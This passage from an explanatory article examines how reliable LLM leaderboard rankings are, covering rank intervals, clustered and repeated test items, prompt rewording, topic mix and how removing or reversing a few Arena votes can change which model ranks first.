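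Organisers of evaluations still publish ordinary bootstrap ranks. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), the report on a competition to detect false statements made by models that process images, gives each system a 95% rank interval from 25,000 resamples. For the top English systems, the estimated probability that a system outranks the next one was only 32% to 45%, and the report rightly warns against reading much into their order. When systems are this close, the rank intervals may also be too narrow.

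### The set of plausible winners

A reader who only wants the best model does not need to know which model is better in each of the 190 pairs. Multiple comparisons with the best, an established statistical method, finds the set of models that could plausibly be the best, given the data. The true best model may score below others by chance, so the method keeps every model within a certain distance of the top score. The distance is large enough that the set includes the true best model in at least 95% of repeated samples.

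With four models, margins of ±6 and independent errors, the distance is 8.9 points, so only A and B are plausible winners in the earlier example. With 20 models, the distance is 11.4 points. This is less than the 15.8 needed to separate all pairs, because the true best model has to be compared with only 19 others.

On a static benchmark, the bootstrap can supply the distance. Each round draws the same questions for all models and records how far the gaps between the models' scores move from their original values. This works better than bootstrapping the ranks, because a tiny change in a gap can make a model's rank jump.

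*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies this method to data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which ranks models by their scores on static benchmarks. When the prompts were resampled, the model in first place was the true best only 0% to 58% of the time. The 95% sets of plausible winners contained 8 to 35 models and included the true best at least 95% of the time. A simulation of Arena showed the same kind of instability.

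The top-ranked model may still be a good choice despite these results. If 20 models are almost equal, the true best will come first about one time in 20, but a user who picks another of them loses very little. The exact percentages depend on how well the calibrated data reproduce the gaps between the leading models, because slightly larger gaps would make the best model easier to identify.

Many comparisons between real scores are also unresolved. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked whether tests were large enough to detect the gaps between ranked models 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. They were too small for 11 of 40 pairs from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and for 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The MMLU-Pro count rose to 6 of 9 after Kotawala allowed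 for similarities between questions on the same subject. These figures apply to one pair at a time, and showing that the first model beats all the others would take still more data.

### Tables that readers check repeatedly

The methods described so far assume that the analyst fixes the sample size in advance and checks the results once, after collecting all the data. Arena's visitors can check the rankings every day, and each check is another chance to see a false lead. Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured this effect in *Rank Confidence Sequences* with six equally good models and 2,000 simulated questions. With Holm's correction at the 5% level, a single planned check produced a false claim in 3.3% or 3.6% of runs, depending on the test. With 200 checks during data collection, at least one false claim appeared in 30% or 51% of runs.

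They solve this by measuring evidence with imaginary bets. For each pair of models, a gambler starts with one unit of money and, on every question, bets part of it on the first model outscoring the second. If the first model isn't really better, the bets don't favor the gambler, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks.

To get ranks, Khosravi and Huo list every possible order of the models, including ties. Each order implies that certain bets should not make money. They average the winnings from those bets and discard the order if the average ever reaches 20. A model's possible ranks are the ones it holds in the remaining orders. Eight models already have 545,835 possible orders, so Khosravi and Huo use a faster method for longer tables. In the simulation with 200 checks, the full method made a false claim in 1.6% of runs.

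Khosravi and Huo also applied their approach to the 20 highest-scoring of 395 models from the first Open LLM Leaderboard. Halfway through MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, it had settled 50% of the pairs of models that differ on the full test. Halfway through WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, it had settled only 2%. By the end, these figures had risen to 99% and 85%, partly because few questions were left that could change the result on that particular test.

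Arena cannot use this method directly, because the method requires every model to answer the same questions and the list of models to be fixed at the start. Arena collects head-to-head votes and keeps adding models. Khosravi and Huo point to separate work by Gu and colleagues on rank sets that are based on head-to-head votes and remain valid when checked repeatedly. Arena's rank spread is not corrected for repeated checks, so a lead that appears one day and disappears the next may have been due to chance.

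### Predicting a model's rank on a new task

Neuhof and Benjamini construct prediction intervals meant to show how a model will rank on a new task, which a rank interval for its average score does not show. They compute a rank interval for each model on each task, then combine each model's intervals into a prediction interval.

Their example uses 15 models and 47 MMLU subjects. For each model, they sort the 47 best possible ranks and take the twelfth lowest, then sort the 47 worst possible ranks and take the twelfth highest. If a new subject comes from the same pool, each limit of its interval is equally likely to fall anywhere in the matching sorted list. The chance that its lower limit falls below the chosen one is therefore at most 12 in 48, or 25%, and so is the chance that its upper limit falls above the chosen one. These two chances and the 5% error rate of the new subject's interval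 add up to at most 55%, so the method guarantees at least 45% coverage.

That is a weak guarantee, though average coverage was never below 69% in the simulations that combined tasks with the same settings. Raising the guarantee to 85% would require using the second-lowest and second-highest limits, which would make the ranges much wider. Even with the weaker guarantee, Llama 3 70B Instruct was the only model whose rank stayed about the same across subjects.

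A prediction interval for a program's rank can be wide because the rank is uncertain on individual datasets or because it varies between datasets. On TabArena, a benchmark for programs that make predictions from tables of data, CAT and RealMLP had identical prediction intervals, but CAT's rank was uncertain on most of the datasets, while RealMLP's was precise on some and uncertain on others. More data would narrow the ranges on individual datasets, but the prediction interval would stay wide if a program really ranks high on some tasks and low on others.

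Neuhof and Benjamini did not produce such ranges for Arena, because its prompt categories overlap and one vote can count in several of them.

### What counts as one observation

A rank interval also depends on what the analyst treats as a random sample. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), the same 15 models answered 100 questions in each of the 57 MMLU subjects, with every question asked using 100 wordings of the prompt. The models are clearly distinguishable if each of the 570,000 answers per model counts as a separate observation. Treating the 57 subjects as the sample leaves the average scores unchanged, but the rank intervals then overlap, and any of three models could rank fourth.

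The first analysis ranks the models on this particular set of answers, while the second estimates how they would rank on other subjects of the same kind, which is what a reader choosing a model for a new subject needs. Treating every answer as a separate observation can also make very small differences statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a gap exceeds a margin chosen in advance, such as two percentage points of accuracy, so that the ranking separates only models that differ by a useful amount.

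Proofs and simulations can show that an interval has the right coverage when its assumptions hold, or that a method fails even then, as the bootstrap does when models tie. They can't show whether Arena's votes or MMLU's subjects meet those assumptions. Neuhof and Benjamini programmed their simulations to draw new tasks from the same distribution as the old ones, so that assumption held by design.

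In a somewhat harder test, on real data, Neuhof and Benjamini set aside ten MMLU subjects at random. Their prediction intervals covered the models' ranks on those subjects at least as often as their nominal rate. But the ten subjects came from the same exam as the other 47, so the test provides little information about how the models would rank on a company's own documents.

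## Changing the prompts

The prompts in a test of 500 algebra problems can change in three ways. Adding 500 problems of the same kind tests whether a model's lead came from a lucky draw. Rephrasing the existing problems tests whether the lead depends on their wording. Replacing half of them with geometry tests whether the lead holds for people who use the model for different work. A ranking can hold under one of these changes and not another, so "robust to prompts" is unclear unless the type of change is specified.

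### New items from the same source

Suppose model A answers 80% of 500 items correctly and model B answers 78%. If the two models had answered separate sets of items, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.78 × 0.22/500) = 2.6 percentage points.

Dividing the 2-point lead by this error gives z = 0.8, far below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

But both models answered the same items, and they were probably right or wrong together on most of them. Only the discordant items, which one model got right and the other got wrong, can separate the two. Suppose there are 50 of these, or 10%. A must then have won 30 and B 20, and the standard error of the gap is

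√((0.10 − 0.02²)/500) = 1.4 percentage points.

This paired calculation gives z = 1.4. The lead is still not significant, but pairing raised z further than tripling the number of items would have. If the same pattern continued, the lead would become significant at about 960 items with pairing, compared with 3,200 without it. The calculation needs each model's result on every item, so a reader who has only the two percentages can't do it.

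Both formulas assume that average scores follow a normal curve, which is a poor approximation on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 items. With 100 independent items, the standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average that includes accuracies near 0 and 100%, where the formula does worst. If a model answers all of 20 items correctly, the standard interval has zero width. The Wilson interval, a better formula for percentages, runs from 84% to 100% for the same result.

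Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely, then updates on the results. For two models tested on the same few items, only their Bayesian methods came close to the right coverage. The main simulations favored the Bayesian methods because they drew accuracies from the same distribution those methods assume. When the accuracies came from a different distribution, the Bayesian methods still generally did no worse than the standard formula.

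### Items that share a source

Clustered items can cause much larger errors. Many benchmarks include several questions about one passage, or several versions of one problem with different names and numbers. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems built from templates. A small maths model answered sets of 100 problems, and the number of templates varied between sets.

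| Templates × versions of each | Standard deviation of the score | 95% intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row, because the formula depends on the number of problems but not on which templates they came from. The correlation between versions of one template was about 0.74. With ten versions of each template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7, so 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

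Clustering is much weaker in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories. The median correlation within a repository was 0.034. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories provided about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

The usual remedy is a clustered standard error. For a comparison of two models, let d be A's score minus B's on an item, and let d̄ be the average of d over all N items. The error of the gap is then

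(1/N) × √( Σ over clusters of (Σ over items in the cluster of (d − d̄))² ).

A passage that is equally hard for both models has little effect on d, so pairing also removes much of the clustering. The remaining clustering comes from one model doing better on particular passages. If the 500 items in the earlier example came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.2 between the values of d in a group, the design effect would be 1.8 and z would fall from 1.4 to 1.05.

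Qiu studied single scores, so the table probably overstates the effect on rankings. Adjusting for task difficulty reduced the correlation within SWE-bench repositories to 0.012, and comparing models on the same tasks also removes most of the effect of difficulty.

Clustered errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered errors gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. When Qiu resampled whole sources, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two repositories. Two repositories give very little information about how much repositories differ. Qiu then estimated the correlation from other data, such as earlier systems' published results, and widened the ordinary intervals to match. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% when each problem was scored on a single attempt.

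### Repeated runs of the same items

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their scores can vary between runs on the same test items. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports three runs on the same eight contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. In the first run, MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832 points and DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 1365. In the third, MiniMax-M2 fell to 1483 and DeepSeek v3.1 rose to 1580, which reversed their order.

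Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, gave eight models the same 105 maths problems three times. They did this in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. In 10 of 12 cases, a single run ranked at least one pair of models in a different order from the majority result of all three runs.

Eight models form 28 pairs, so reversing one pair lowers Kendall's tau only from 1 to 0.93. The same pairs differed significantly with one run as with three, so the reversals mostly involved models that the test could not separate. Using two runs removed about 83% of the reversals, although the three-run result used for comparison included those two runs.

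Repeating a test is not the same as adding items. With N items and R runs, the variance of a score is

B/N + W/(N × R),

where B is the variance between items in the model's chance of success and W is the average variance between runs on one item. More runs reduce only the second term. As *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis was running AIME25, a maths competition with 30 problems, ten times in fall 2025. Suppose a model scores 70% on such a test, and B and W are equal. The standard error is 8.4 points with one run and 6.2 with ten. Treating the 300 answers as independent would give 2.6 points, which is far too small for a claim about other problems of the same kind.

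Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues report an accuracy of 79.7% for Grok 4, with an interval from 74.9% to 83.8%. That interval matches the one for 315 independent answers, but the answers covered only 105 different problems. If Grok 4 had answered every problem the same way each time, the interval would run from 71% to 86%. o3-mini came second with 77.5%.

### How many tasks a ranking needs

In *DashArena*, Wang and Deng (2026) measured how quickly a ranking stabilizes as tasks are added. They ranked seven models on building interactive data dashboards, with human-made dashboards as an eighth entrant. An automated judge compared pairs of dashboards on 120 tasks, and they fitted a Bradley-Terry model to its verdicts to score the entrants. They then drew random subsets of the tasks, refitted the scores and compared each new ranking with the ranking from all 120 tasks.

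| Tasks in the subset | Average Kendall's tau | Average number of reversed pairs, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.810 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 0.867 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.945 | 0.8 |

These figures overstate how well the order would hold on a new set of tasks, because every subset comes from the 120 tasks behind the full ranking. If σ² is the task-to-task variance of the gap between two models, the difference between their average gap on n of the 120 tasks and their average gap on all 120 has variance σ²(1/n − 1/120). The difference between their average gaps on two separate sets of 120 tasks has variance 2σ²/120. These variances are equal when n is 40, so a new set of 120 tasks would agree with the original about as well as a subset of 40 does, with a tau between 0.81 and 0.87.

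The same overlap explains why the same system ranked first in all 300 random 100-task subsets. GPT-5.5 led the full ranking, but its confidence interval overlapped that of the human-made dashboards.

The bottom of a ranking can also be more stable than the top. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight open models by how consistently they analysed the structure of a prompt, then resampled whole prompts. The two least consistent models kept their places in 99% and 86% of resamples. The top two each kept theirs in 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The ranking is therefore better at showing which model to avoid than which one to choose. The study can no longer be repeated with new prompts, because providers withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks.

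### New wording for the same items

Research from 2023 and 2024 made prompt wording a standard concern. Sclar and colleagues changed details such as capital letters, spaces and separators, and *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites their work as evidence that model rankings are sensitive to format. Mizrahi and colleagues studied paraphrased instructions, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses their work to criticise papers that report results from a single prompt. Neuhof and Benjamini based their rank intervals on MMLU data that Polo and colleagues had produced with 100 prompt wordings.

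In that data, wording mattered less than subject. When Neuhof and Benjamini treated the 100 wordings as the sample, the 15 models were about as easy to tell apart as when every answer counted separately. The result was similar when they used only 57 wordings to match the number of subjects, so having more wordings than subjects does not explain it. Within individual subjects, the gaps between models also varied more from question to question than from wording to wording.

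These intervals describe an average over many wordings, but most benchmarks use only one. If the gap between two models varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average over 100 wordings has a standard error of 0.2 points. A benchmark with a single wording has a standard error of 2 points from the choice of wording, which adding questions does not reduce.

Some of the sensitivity comes from the grading. A program that looks for an exact string will mark a correct synonym wrong, and a new prompt template can change the form of a model's answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 templates on six benchmarks. When a language model graded the answers instead of a rigid rule, scores varied much less and the rankings from different templates agreed better. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based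 Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that paraphrasing the questions left rankings largely intact, although it exposed weaknesses in the models. *ReliableEval* (2025) reports substantial sensitivity in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gives a way to estimate how many rewordings a test needs. These findings are compatible, since rewording can move every model's score without changing the order much.

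In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and more kinds of change. When they checked the altered questions, 99.8% still had all the information needed to answer them. The table gives the loss in accuracy for four of the eight models, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the most harmful change in its group, so a typical change would reduce accuracy by less.

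| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. GPT-5 lost about 5 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, so a GPT-5 lead over Claude of less than that could disappear with an unfavorable paraphrase. Typos and spacing changes hurt every model. On the most damaging of these changes, step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

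A single change to the prompts altered the order of the six open-weight models (those anyone can download) in 63% of cases. This count includes cases in which only two nearly equal models swapped places, so the correlation between the old and new ranks is more informative. Without worked examples in the prompt, the correlation was between 0.63 and 0.67 for added quotation marks or line breaks, and between 0.87 and 0.91 for split words or spaces around punctuation. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so some of the changes in order may come from randomness in the answers.

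Ordinary paraphrasing probably either affects ranks less than it did in 2023, or part of the earlier effect came from faulty grading. The evidence does not show the same for formatting and typos. The 63% figure covers only Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and newer versions have since replaced both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so it is unclear how much new wording would reorder today's leading models. The question matters mainly for static benchmarks, because Arena's scores already average over many wordings, including ones with typos.

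### A new mix of topics

A model's score on a sample of prompts can depend more on the mix of topics than on which prompts are drawn from each topic. Qiu sorted the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. When each sample consisted of 12 whole groups, so that the mix varied between samples, ordinary 95% intervals contained the overall score only 58% of the time, compared with 99% when the mix was fixed.

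To see how a ranking depends on the mix, an analyst can let each model's strength vary with the prompt. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, do this with a contextual Bradley-Terry model. The strength of model i on a prompt is

θᵢ = bᵢ + cᵢ₁x₁ + cᵢ₂x₂ + …

Each x describes a feature of the prompt. For example, x₁ might be 1 for a coding prompt and 0 otherwise. The number bᵢ is the model's strength when every x is zero, and each c is how much a feature raises or lowers that strength. The fit estimates all the b and c values from the votes.

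Suppose A leads B by 30 points on prompts without code, but the gap shifts 50 points in B's favor on prompts that involve code, so A trails by 20 points on those. If 20% of prompts involve code, A leads by 20 points on average. At 60% the models are tied, and above that B ranks first, even though neither model has changed.

Avelar Menendez and colleagues fitted this model to a release of about 140,000 Arena votes, using ten language models and ten prompt tags. The table gives the estimated ranks of five language models on prompts that have a single tag, with 95% rank intervals in brackets.

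| Model | Code | Math | Creativity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (1–7) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 1 (1–7) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 2 (1–7) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1–1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 4 (1–7) | 7 (2–9) | 5 (2–9) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 9 (7–10) | 10 (10–10) | 8 (2–10) |

Most of these intervals are wide. For maths, six of the ten models could be first. But a few differences are clear, such as Grok-4's lead on prompts that make specific demands. Rankings differ more sharply between combinations of tags. Grok-4 is last on complex coding prompts and first on creative prompts, and each interval contains only that rank. Qwen-Max is second for coding (interval 1 to 3) and ninth for creative work (interval 4 to 10).

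The most striking entries warrant caution. The full results contain 100 intervals for single tags, so about five could be wrong, and readers tend to notice the extreme ones. The researchers also split long conversations into separate comparisons and treated these as independent, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. The statistical model also adds up the effects of tags, so it can't show, for example, that a language model is unusually good at prompts that are both creative and technical.

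Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which Frick and colleagues introduced in 2025, produces a separate ranking for every prompt instead of using fixed tags. It trains a language model to predict each competing model's Bradley-Terry score from the prompt. Few prompts receive enough votes to rank the models on those votes alone, so the predictions depend on what the trained model has learned from other prompts.

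Static benchmarks can be divided by topic more directly, but a different ranking in each topic does not prove that models have different specialities. In the MMLU data, Neuhof and Benjamini found several distinct groups of models in high school macroeconomics but could not separate any of the models in abstract algebra. Virology was almost as uninformative as algebra, but clinical knowledge had a clear winner. If two models answer 100 questions and exactly one of them is right on 20, the gap between their scores in a single run has a margin of error of about 9 points, so close models will often swap places between subjects by chance.

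The topics may also be too similar to represent topics in general. According to *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026), MMLU subjects from the same domain tend to be easy or hard for the same models, even after adjusting for each model's overall strength. The 57 subjects are therefore not independent. If they fell into four equal domains, with a correlation of 0.1 between subjects in the same domain, they would provide about as much information as 25 independent subjects.

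Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the seven branches of maths in their test, from algebra to probability. The branches differed greatly in difficulty, but a statistical model with a single ranking of the language models across all branches fitted best by a criterion that penalises complexity. Letting each language model's strength vary by branch would have added 42 terms. With only about 15 problems in each branch, the test could easily have missed moderate differences in strength between branches. One would also expect a more stable ranking across branches of maths than across coding and creative writing, because the branches are more alike.

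### When to use a partial order

A partial order ranks one model above another only when the evidence is strong enough to settle their order. Avelar Menendez and colleagues build one for a given kind of prompt by calculating simultaneous 95% intervals for the gaps between all pairs of models. They place a model above another only if every value in the interval for their gap favors it. The models with none above them form a set of plausible winners.

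In an older Arena release with about 55,000 votes, for example, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 ranked first on prompts of 14 to 88 tokens (words or pieces of words), its June version second and Vicuna-7b last. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 took third and fourth place, but their order was uncertain. For prompts of 89 to 131 tokens, only the first two places were certain. Beyond 1,127 tokens, any of the five models could have held any rank.

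More votes would help rank the pairs that a partial order of this kind leaves open, but they can't resolve real differences between topics. If Qwen-Max is better at coding and Grok-4 is better at creative work, neither is better overall until someone decides how much each task should count. An organisation that knows its workload can set those weights and get a full order. A public table for readers with different needs should either state its weights or place one model above another only when the first is better in all the main topics. A full order is justified when there is enough data to rank every pair and the reader's work resembles the mix of tasks used to compute the scores.

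### Prompts outside the pool

Resampling shows how much a ranking depends on the particular items, wordings or topics in a pool. Wang and Deng went beyond random subsets by leaving out one topic at a time, and found that no single topic decides the ranking. Tau never fell below 0.857, which means that at most two of the 28 pairs of systems reversed order, and no system moved more than two places. When they gave every topic equal weight, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash swapped places. But all the tasks come from popular dashboards on one public website, Tableau Public, so resampling them can't test the ranking on kinds of dashboards that people build only inside companies.

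Reweighting also cannot correct for tasks that have no chance of being sampled. In one of Qiu's experiments, all 40 SWE-bench tasks in a sample had to come from a single repository. Only three of the 12 repositories had enough tasks, so tasks from the other nine could never appear.

A contextual model will produce a ranking for a prompt unlike any in the pool, but that ranking depends on the formula the model assumes. In the prompt-length example, each language model's strength changes by a fixed amount per token, its slope, so the order for very long prompts depends only on the slopes. The votes did not show clear differences between the slopes, so the rank intervals for long prompts correctly widened to include every rank. If the slopes had differed clearly, the same formula would have given narrow intervals for prompts far longer than any in the data, whether or not the straight-line pattern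 continued.

A reader can calculate how different the missing prompts would have to be to reverse a ranking. Suppose A leads B by 20 points on the pool, but a quarter of a company's prompts are of a kind missing from the pool. The company's average gap is then 0.75 × 20 plus 0.25 times the unknown gap on those prompts. B leads overall if it is ahead by more than 60 points on them, which means winning more than about 59% of the votes. Gaps of that size between topics are common enough that the company should test both models on its own prompts before relying on the 20-point lead.

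## Reanalysing the votes

Testing a ranking on new prompts requires new data, but researchers can also test its stability using votes a platform has already published. They can remove or reverse some votes, or adjust for the style of the answers, then refit the scores and see whether the order changes. In the best-known example, Huang and colleagues found that removing two of the 57,477 votes in an early release of Arena's data changed which model came first.

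### Finding the most influential votes

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimate the effect of each vote separately. If y is the result of a vote (1 for a win by the first model, 0 for a loss) and p is the fitted chance of that win, removing the vote changes the scores by approximately

−H⁻¹ x (y − p).

Here x has a 1 for the first model, a −1 for the second and zeros for the others. H is the curvature of the log-likelihood, as in Arena's interval formula. The term y − p measures how surprising the result was. If a model had a 95% chance of winning and lost, y − p is −0.95, so removing that loss raises the model's score nearly twice as much as removing a loss in an even match, where y − p is −0.5.

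To test first place, the method works as follows:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes, and start with the leader and its closest rival.
2. Estimate how much the gap between them would shrink without each vote. Votes against other models count too.
3. Remove the votes with the largest estimated effects.
4. Refit the scores without those votes and check whether the order has changed. If not, try the leader against the next rival.

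Because of the refit, any reversal the method reports is real. However, the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also cause a reversal, especially if several votes matter only in combination. Each count is therefore an upper limit on the number of votes needed. The check takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

Huang and colleagues ran it on seven sets of votes and, for comparison, on two sets of sports results.

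| Archive | Judge | Removed to change first place | Share of the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
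| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | None | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-Bench | Human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Other places in the Chatbot Arena table were just as easy to change. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five, and removing a single vote, in which Gemini Pro beat Mixtral 8x7B, changed which were in the top ten.

### The two votes that decided first place

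The top two models in the Chatbot Arena archive were both versions of GPT-4, and the two decisive votes were losses by one of them, GPT-4-0125-preview, to much weaker models. In one, a visitor asked how to write Python classes that other people could install. GPT-4 gave complete instructions with code, but the visitor preferred a shorter answer from Vicuna-13b that broke off mid-sentence. In the other, a student asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred StripedHyena-Nous-7B's list of mostly general AI applications with little connection to C++.

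Without these two losses, GPT-4-0125-preview overtakes GPT-4-1106-preview. Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about which model originally ranked first, but removing a model's losses can only raise its score, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have started second.

GPT-5.1 was shown both pairs of answers and predicted that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's answer each time. This is weak evidence that two mistaken votes decided the ranking, because surprising losses have the most influence, so the method tends to pick votes that look odd whether or not they are mistakes. The method also ignores what the answers said, and another loss to the same opponent would have had the same effect. GPT-4-1106-preview may have had equally strange losses, and removing only its rival's losses favours the rival.

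### Why two votes were enough

Huang and colleagues also removed 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each archive. The Chatbot Arena leader stayed first in 77 of the 100 runs. When they removed only 0.1%, it stayed first in 97.

Removing a random 1% of votes typically shifts the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error. Doing so reversed the order of the two GPT-4 versions in 23% of runs, so the lead was only about 0.07 standard errors. The runs with 0.1% removed give a similar figure, 0.06. Both are far below the 1.96 needed for significance, so the two versions were effectively tied. A new sample of the same size would have put them in the opposite order about 48% of the time.

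In the other eight archives, the leader stayed first in all 100 runs, but this is weak evidence that those rankings are reliable. Even a lead of 0.3 standard errors, which is far from significant, would hold 99.9% of the time when 1% of votes are removed at random.

A simple approximation relates the number of influential votes to the size of the lead. Suppose two models each have n votes against evenly matched opponents. Removing one of the lower model's losses raises its score by about 347/n points, and the standard error of the gap is 347 × √(2/n). If the lead is z standard errors, the number of votes to remove is therefore about

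z × √(2n).

The number can be half as large if the removed votes are upsets or direct matches between the two models.

By this formula, even a statistically significant lead can depend on a tiny share of the votes. Models in Arena's November 2026 text table have an average of 43,000 votes each. If two models each have that many, removing about 575 votes would reverse a lead of 1.96 standard errors. That is 0.006% of the table's 9.2 million votes. Most of those votes compare other models, so they lower the percentage but have little effect on the gap between these two.

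The percentages also make rankings from small archives look robust. Removing six matches changes the top tennis player, but six is about 2% of the 278 matches, so the tennis ranking looks far more robust than the basketball one. If matches were spread evenly among the competitors, the formula gives a lead of roughly 0.6 to 1.1 standard errors in tennis and 0.2 to 0.4 in basketball, neither of which is significant.

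For MT-Bench with expert judges, the same calculation gives GPT-4 a lead of roughly 2 to 4 standard errors over Claude v1. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses experts and carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also compares only six models, with a clearer gap at the top. When the researchers removed all of the second-placed model's matches from the Chatbot Arena archive, the number of votes needed to change the leader rose from 2 to 38. It rose to 63 when they removed the models in second to fifth place. Much of the difference in robustness between the archives could therefore come from which models they compare, regardless of who judges them.

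Huang and colleagues repeated the check with ranks based on confidence intervals, where models share first place if no other model's interval is entirely above theirs. Removing 29 votes from Chatbot Arena, or 25 from Search Arena, added another model to the group in first place. They conclude that the fragility does not come from ignoring statistical uncertainty. But any cut-off will have some models close to it, and adding one more to a list of possible winners is a much smaller change than replacing the winner. The WebDev Arena result is more serious, because a model that had been alone in first place had to share it. That required removing 160 votes, or 1.5% of the archive.

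### Reversing and adding votes

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method from removing votes to also reversing the results of existing votes and adding new ones. For each added vote, the search could choose which two models were compared and which one won. The table gives the number of changes needed to replace the leader.

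| Archive | Removed, Huang and colleagues | Removed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, visitors | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, language model | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 50 | 25 | No change found |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 179 | 12 | No change found |
| MT-Bench, experts | 92 | 92 | 46 | No change found |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
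| ATP tennis | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

"No change found" means that the search failed even after adding votes equal to 5% of the archive.

The two papers report different numbers of removals for four of the seven archives. Ties don't explain the difference, because both papers count them the same way and the numbers differ even for basketball, which has no ties. The cause is unknown.

The smaller counts are more informative, because both teams refitted the scores to confirm each change of leader. If removing 18 votes changes the leader on WebDev Arena, the search that needed 179 missed a smaller set. The 179 also looks wrong compared with the paper's own count for reversing votes. Reversing a vote in an even match has twice the effect of removing it, so removals should take at most about twice as many votes. They took 1.5 to 2 times as many in the other six archives, but 15 times as many on WebDev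 Arena. With Huang and colleagues' figure of 18, the ratio would be 1.5.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues then set a stricter test, in which the lower model had to overtake the higher one by enough that their 95% intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average. In Chatbot Arena, for example, removing 2 votes reversed the order of the models in 22nd and 23rd place, and removing 19 also separated their intervals. In WebDev Arena, the numbers were 3 and 342 for the models in 12th and 13th place.

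These were the easiest cases, because the researchers picked the neighbouring pair in each table that was closest to passing the stricter test. They also entered every vote as two rows of data, and if their interval formula treats the rows as independent, the intervals are too narrow and separate too easily. Even so, the test shows that a biased selection of votes can produce a convincing lead for the wrong model. Nineteen votes is about 1% of the average model's total in this archive.

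The ranking as a whole changed little. Reversing 30 carefully chosen votes changed the order of about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models, giving a Kendall's tau of about 0.985 between the old and new Chatbot Arena rankings. Removing 30 carefully chosen votes changed the order of about six pairs. When the researchers picked the votes at random, tau stayed very close to 1.

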